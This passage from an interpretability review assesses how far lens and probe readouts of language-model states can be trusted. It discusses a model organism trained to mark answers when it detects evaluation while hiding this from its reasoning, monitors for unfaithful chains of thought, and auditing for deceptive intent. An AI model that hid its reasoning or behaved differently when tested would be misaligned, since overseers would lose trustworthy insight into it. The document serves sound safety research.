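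But a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, just as text with no influence on the answer would. To tell the two apart, researchers have to introduce a mistake and see whether the check corrects it. Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes did not follow it and gave a wrong one. In their earlier summary, they report that 12% of self-checking steps in a Qwen model and 21% in Nemotron scored below 0.005. Most checks therefore had some measurable influence, but it may have been slight because the threshold is so low.

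Scalena and colleagues introduced mistakes into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on both sides of the boundary. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. With half of the numbers altered, the rates were 27% and 72%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. In the runs with altered early text, the researchers deleted everything after the boundary, so no later check could correct the errors. In the other runs, the model still had the complete and correct early reasoning.

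Altering half the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the answer was not fixed at the boundary. The model may have used later calculations as a check, or it may have copied an altered number from a sentence that stated the result. Separating these explanations would require altering the calculations while leaving every statement of the answer intact.

A model can also reverse a confident answer. In one MMLU question about Python, a probe gave DeepSeek-R1's first choice a probability of about 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the question concerned a newer version of the language, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Such reversals and second thoughts occurred 0.045 times per step in ordinary MMLU responses, compared with 0.020 in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%. Boppana and colleagues take this difference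 as a sign that these changes and doubts usually reflect real uncertainty. But they also occurred in the high-confidence responses, so some expressions of doubt appear without any visible change in the model's preference.

Text written after an answer can also correct the answer or make it wrong. When Wenkai Li and colleagues followed finished reasoning with a request to verify each step, Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on a set of 40 logical deduction puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA. However, this text came from an added instruction rather than the model's usual tendency to keep writing.

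The distinction matters for training methods that penalise text written after the model has committed to an answer. *Drop the Act* describes one that uses a probe to detect such steps and filters training examples accordingly, aiming to make reasoning shorter and more faithful. A probe for commitment doesn't measure whether a step would have caught a mistake if there had been one, so this training could also remove useful checks.

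## How far a readout can be trusted

When researchers use a probe to shorten a model's reasoning or filter its training data, the probe's mistakes carry over into the result. A lens's mistakes likewise carry over into conclusions about intermediate steps that rely on it. A readout can show a word that the state doesn't hold, miss a concept that the state holds, or show the right word at a misleading layer.

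### Three kinds of error

A false reading is a word that ranks high although the state doesn't hold the concept. This can happen because related words have overlapping directions, or because some words score well whatever the state contains. Searching many sites also produces chance matches. If an irrelevant word reached the top five at 1% of sites, and the sites were independent, the chance of it appearing at least once in Gemma's grid of 272 sites for the Dallas question would be $1-0.99^{272}$, or about 94%. Neighbouring sites resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but finding a word somewhere in the grid is still weak evidence that the state holds the concept. To test for false readings, researchers can look for the same word, by the same criterion, in prompts where the concept plays no part.

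A readout misses a concept when the model's state holds it but the readout doesn't show it. The concept may take several tokens to write, its direction may vary with context and cancel out in the lens's average, or the model may represent it in a form unlike any word, as with the length of a line. Researchers can test for a miss by copying the whole state into another prompt and checking whether the answer changes to match, even though the lens shows nothing, as Zahedi and colleagues did for antonyms.

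A readout makes a timing error when it shows the correct word at an earlier or later layer than the one where the model formed it. The logit lens often shows the word too late, while the tuned lens can show it too early. Researchers can test the timing by replacing the intermediate result at one layer after another and seeing at which layers the answer changes to match, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the arithmetic chain.

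It isn't always clear whether a surprising reading is an error. Dalton applied the Jacobian lens to written additions by the Olmo-3 models, reading layer 23 just before the result in the line "6 + 8 + 1 = 15". In the base model, the lens gave 14 a probability of 37% and 15 only 7.5%, and it also favoured 14 in the three later versions. This is wrong as a prediction of the next word, but it may be a correct reading of an intermediate step, because 14 is the sum before adding the carry. Only an edit to the model's internal state could show whether the model was using the 14.

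### What each control rules out

The most useful comparison for a reading is a plausible wrong word. If "Ohio" ranks as high as "Texas" on the Dallas question, the lens may only be listing states. A random vocabulary entry is a weaker comparison because almost any state would outrank it. In the ordering puzzles that Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma, wrong answers were readable more often than right ones, so finding the right answer there was uninformative.

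Random directions show how large an effect any direction of the same length would have, and they matter most for edits. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) examined 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, went along with a falsehood in the prompt while the lens still ranked the true word highly. Removing the direction of the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases. As controls, the study also tried removing a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word and the direction of the true word, and none of these restored the correct answer in any case.

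These controls show that the restored answers aren't explained by general damage or by the loss of just any word, but they don't confirm that the lens was right about the true word. The model may recall the right answer anew from the question once it can't easily say the false word. Davide and Collovà also removed the direction of a probe that detected truth with 77% accuracy, and this restored no answers. However, the probe came from layer 10 and the word directions from layers 19 to 29, so depth may explain the difference.

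A position control shows whether a word's reading is specific to one token or common to the whole prompt. Researchers can shuffle the readings among the prompt's tokens or compare the position of interest with the others. If "Texas" ranked equally high at every token of the Dallas question, its appearance at "Dallas" would be weak evidence of where the model worked out the state. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* includes a similar check for edits. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question, instead of to the image of a dog, changed none of the answers.

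Testing a readout on held-out prompts guards against choices that fit accidents in the data. Researchers choose a layer, a token position, a cut-off and often a list of words. If they make these choices on the same prompts they use to measure success, even a useless readout can look good.

The last comparison is between the detector and a simple classifier given only the text. Hidden states encode the words the model has read, so the detector may work only because it picks up information that anyone could get from the prompt. The comparison shows whether the hidden states contribute anything more.

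### How word priors can draw a convincing map

A readout can be wrong without looking noisy. The vision study used a small trained adapter to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. The adapter turns each image into a grid of patches, each taking up one token position. For photographs of a dog on grass, the study compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at every patch and layer.

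With the Jacobian lens, "dog" already scored highest on the dog's patches at layer 12 of 78. With the logit lens, "grass" scored highest almost everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" scored highest on the dog's patches only from the middle of the model. The logit lens map alone would suggest that the language model gradually works out what is in the picture.

Word priors alone can produce such patterns. A word's score is the inner product of its direction $d_w$ with the state $h$. If $\bar h$ is the average state over many images, the score has two parts:

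$$\langle d_w,h\rangle=\langle d_w,\bar h\rangle+\langle d_w,h-\bar h\rangle.$$

The first part is the word's prior, which is the same for every patch, and the second depends on what the patch shows. Suppose the prior is 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and each word gains 1 point on patches that show its animal. "Dog" then wins by 6 to 3 on patches of a dog and by 5 to 4 on patches of a cat. A map made only from pictures of dogs would look perfect, even though the lens would also label cats as dogs.

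The researchers therefore repeated the test with six images of dogs and six of cats, using human-drawn outlines to decide which patches belonged to each animal. They calculated a discrimination margin:

$$M=P(\text{“dog” beats “cat”}\mid\text{dog patch})-P(\text{“dog” beats “cat”}\mid\text{cat patch}).$$

In the invented example, both probabilities are 1 and the margin is zero. In GLM, the logit lens gave "dog" the higher score on the cats' patches until around layer 45. Its margin was unstable before about layer 50 and fell to zero near layer 25 and again near layers 41 to 43. The Jacobian lens had a positive margin at every depth.

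The logit lens failed in the early layers because the adapter's outputs don't align with word embeddings. At the input, an image token's cosine similarity to its closest word embedding averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. The map of the dog emerging in the middle layers therefore mostly shows when the logit lens becomes able to read the model's state.

This favours the Jacobian lens for GLM, but twelve images are a small sample, and the researchers fitted the word directions on images rather than on ordinary text. The Jacobian lens had no such advantage in three smaller Qwen3 models with the same kind of adapter, where it discriminated only weakly or only in the last layers, and the logit lens did better late in the model. Researchers therefore need to repeat the control for each model.

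### When two readouts agree

Some studies validate a readout by comparing it with another. Wenkai Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find when a model commits to an answer, and compared it with two other methods on whether the model's state favoured the correct answer, yes or no. The tuned lens matched the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. Patchscopes, which has a language model describe the state, matched it on 75.6% of 8,864 steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer.

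The agreement between the two lenses is weaker evidence than it looks. Both put the same state through the model's output layer, and both read that state at the end of a sentence, where it mainly predicts the next word. Comparing the lenses therefore can't reveal a miss caused by the shared output layer or by reading the wrong token.

Agreement also depends on how often each method says yes. If two unrelated readouts each say no at 95% of steps, they agree $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

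$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement could matter a great deal for Patchscopes. At the middle layers, Patchscopes alone found the answer at 24.4% of steps, and the logit lens alone found it at none. These figures would be the same if the logit lens never found the answer. The two methods would then agree only when Patchscopes also found nothing, which is at 75.6% of steps, and kappa would be zero. This may be close to what happened, because the answer's probability under the logit lens rose mostly in the last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise came in the final 13% of layers on most benchmarks.

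The one-sided disagreement between the logit lens and Patchscopes doesn't show which method is right. Patchscopes may have found answers that the logit lens missed, or the describing model may have guessed them. If the logit lens often misses the answer, it can overstate unfaithfulness, because its misses count as mismatches once the text contains the answer. Wenkai Li and colleagues instead interpret the disagreement as a sign that the logit lens is conservative, and conclude that an independent method confirms any unfaithfulness it detects.

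Agreement between methods is better evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. For the arithmetic chain, Gurnee and colleagues also located the steps using average states that involve neither the lens nor the output layer. An error in the lens is very unlikely to have produced the same depths in both experiments.

### A test against a known label

The most direct way to check a readout is to test it on a model where researchers already know what it should find. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the section sign (§) to its answers when it recognises that it is being tested. They used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that do this whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed almost all mention of evaluation and of the sign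 from the model's written reasoning, but kept the sign in its answers.

The sign then serves as a label for each prompt. It depends strongly on the model's instructions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the instructions described an evaluation, and in none when they denied one. Without such instructions, it depends mostly on the question's format. It appeared in nearly all answers to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so it indicates that the model has detected a test-like question more than that it has recognized a safety test.

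The researchers then tried to predict the sign from hidden states before the model wrote it. They measured success by the AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC in Xun's study. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative case,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac12P(s_+=s_-).$$

Suppose a readout gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three prompts that lead to the sign, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that don't. If each prompt in the first group is paired with each in the second, the prompt that leads to the sign scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance. The AUC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't set a threshold or give the number of false alarms a monitor would raise.

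For the Jacobian lens, the score was the probability that the lens gave to a list of words about evaluation. One version used a published readout, and another used an extended list and subtracted the score of words about ordinary use. The team also tested ten linear probes and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The table gives the AUC measured just before the model begins to reason.

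| Prompts | Published Jacobian readout | Extended word list | Best probe | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The last two sets of prompts are about evaluation awareness itself, and on Triggers no method did clearly better than chance. The published readout was close to chance on three of the four sets. Because the extended list used the same lens and states, the choice of words must be part of the problem. The lens may show "exam" or "quiz" where the list contains only "evaluation".

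The improvement to 0.717 is probably overstated, because the extended list was the best of 22 readouts on these same prompts. The oracle's results show how much such a choice can matter. The oracle scored 0.632 with its best of 18 readouts, while the untrained base model scored only 0.362 with that same readout. But the base model scored 0.580 with its own best of the 18, which removed most of the oracle's advantage.

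An even simpler predictor on BBH is the puzzle's first word, which is either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than any readout in the table. An AUC of 0.777 on this set is therefore no evidence that the lens detects awareness.

The low scores elsewhere don't prove that the states hold a concept that the lens misses. The model may recognise the test only later, while it reasons, or it may have learned to link the sign to the format of the question without representing anything like "evaluation". One probe direction performed slightly below chance at detection, with a median AUC of 0.485, but adding it to the states raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%.

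### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Their detector, VERITAS, judges whether a written chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. They compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question and used the Jacobian lens to find words whose directions separate the two. For a new chain, they measure how strongly the hidden states align with these directions across layers and stages of the reasoning, and how the alignment changes. A simple linear classifier (logistic regression) then uses these measurements to classify the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

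VERITAS was evaluated by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful reasoning chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, for which chance is 0.5. Over five datasets, it averaged 0.749 with a Qwen3 model and 0.737 with Llama 3.1. The best single baseline for Qwen3 traces the answer's probability through the reasoning and reached 0.655. For Llama, the best was a linear probe on the last token of the chain, which reached 0.644. Other baselines measured how surprising the text was to the model or asked the model for an answer before the chain ended. A language model that judged the text alone averaged 0.575 on the Qwen3 chains.

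VERITAS's lead is smaller when it is compared with the best baseline on each dataset, because different baselines do well on different datasets. On three of the Qwen3 datasets, VERITAS scored 0.852, 0.765 and 0.719, while the best baseline for each scored 0.819, 0.730 and 0.709. Choosing the best baseline after seeing the results favours the baselines, so the fair difference is somewhere between these gaps and the average lead of nine points. On the BonaFide dataset, a plain probe on the middle token had a higher AUC than VERITAS (0.898 compared with 0.883).

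It is also unclear how much the lens itself contributes. The probes read the state at one token, whereas VERITAS combines many layers and stages, so it would have more information even without translating the states into words. A probe on the same grid of raw states would separate the effect of the extra information from that of the translation. A classifier trained on the text would also be a useful comparison, because VERITAS learned from labelled examples and the language model acting as judge did not. The study is good evidence that hidden states help to detect unfaithful chains, but weaker evidence that the words of the lens explain how the reasoning went wrong.

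### Using a lens after further training

Donnelly and colleagues fitted their readouts on the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one, so that the readouts would contain no information about the new sign. Researchers often do the same to save compute, but training can change the coordinates that a lens relies on. A tuned lens can even fail on other states of the model it was trained on, as happened with CODI.

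Dalton tested this with a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B, using 616 texts. Dalton then applied the lens to three successive later versions: one trained on example answers (SFT), one trained on preferences between answers (DPO), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR). Each test used the base model's matrix $J_\ell$, followed by the normalisation and output layer of either the later version or the base model.

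The test covered 30 places where a written addition uses a carry. The table gives the median rank of the number that comes next in the text, where 1 is best.

| Version | Before the carry, own output layer | Before the carry, base output layer | Before the result, own output layer | Before the result, base output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
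| RLVR | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After further training, the base model's output layer still ranked the carry near the top, but someone who used each version's own output layer would have concluded that the training had removed the carry from the state. Just before the result, the transfer worked either way, so a lens can pass a check at one token and fail badly a few tokens earlier. The states had also changed most in the late layer just before the carry, where the readout failed.

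The good ranks for "1" before a carry need a separate control. When two numbers are added, a carry can only be 1, so an output layer that tends to rank "1" highly in additions would do well at all of these places. The base output layer didn't always do so, since before the carry in "8 + 1 (carry) = 9" it put several forms of the word "carry" at the top and "1" only in 82nd place. But a comparison with similar lines where no carry follows would show how much of the good ranking comes from such a tendency. The readings before the sum are more convincing because sums vary.

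Dalton didn't refit the lens on the later versions, so the experiment can't show whether changes in the output layer or in the layers before it caused the mismatch. Refitting is safer when it is practical, and Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten texts gave a useful lens. To compare versions, researchers can hold one output layer fixed, as Dalton did, and report what happens with the other.

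### How much researchers trust the lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens "an imperfect tool" that captures the model's workspace only approximately and incompletely, but they consider it good enough to uncover a great deal of structure. They base their case more on the effects of swapping or removing the directions that correspond to words than on the lists of words the lens produces.

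Nanda largely accepts that case and considers the experiments on multi-step questions, especially the arithmetic chain, strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many parts of the network can use. But Nanda doubts that these results correspond one to one with vocabulary tokens, and sees the lens as one of several approximate ways to reach them, so users can expect both misses and false readings. Nanda also expects the errors to matter more for edits than for readings, because removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept in place and disturbs other content. On this view, the lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

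The two positions differ mainly in whether they need single lens readings to be reliable. Averages over many prompts, backed by edits, can establish a general pattern even if single readings are often wrong, but an auditor looking for a rare problem depends on the single readings. Suppose a model intends to deceive in 10 prompts out of 1,010, and the word "trick" appears in the lens on 80% of those and on 5% of the rest. The auditor gets 58 alarms, of which 8 are real. The share of real cases rises from 1% among all prompts to 14% among the flagged ones, which is a great help in deciding where to look, but most alarms are still false. Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that readouts for a subtle state such as evaluation awareness can be considerably worse than this.

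Nanda's caution therefore seems right for individual readings, especially when a word doesn't appear. A reading is much more trustworthy when the concept is common, fits in one token, appears in the middle layers, ranks above plausible alternatives, and changes the answer as expected when swapped for another.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge a finding based on a readout only if the study gives at least the following:

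- **The lens and the model.** This includes the exact version on which the researchers fitted the lens, the texts they used, and whose output layer they applied if the model has since had more training.
- **The search.** A study should state how many layers, tokens, word lists and readouts the researchers tried, and whether they chose among them on separate prompts. "Texas appeared in the top five" means little without the number of places where it could have appeared.
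- **The rate for wrong words.** Plausible alternatives should face the same criterion at the same sites, and the right word should also face it in prompts where it doesn't belong.
- **A text-only baseline.** For a detector, this should be a classifier trained on the same examples, and the results should appear for each dataset as well as on average.
- **Both kinds of mistake.** Accuracy or agreement alone can hide a readout that almost never finds anything, so a study needs separate rates for false readings and misses, with their uncertainty.
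- **An edit, if the claim is about what the model uses.** The study should name the replacement value and compare the effect with random directions of equal size and with a copy of the whole state. For a claim about order, the researchers need to repeat the edit at several layers.
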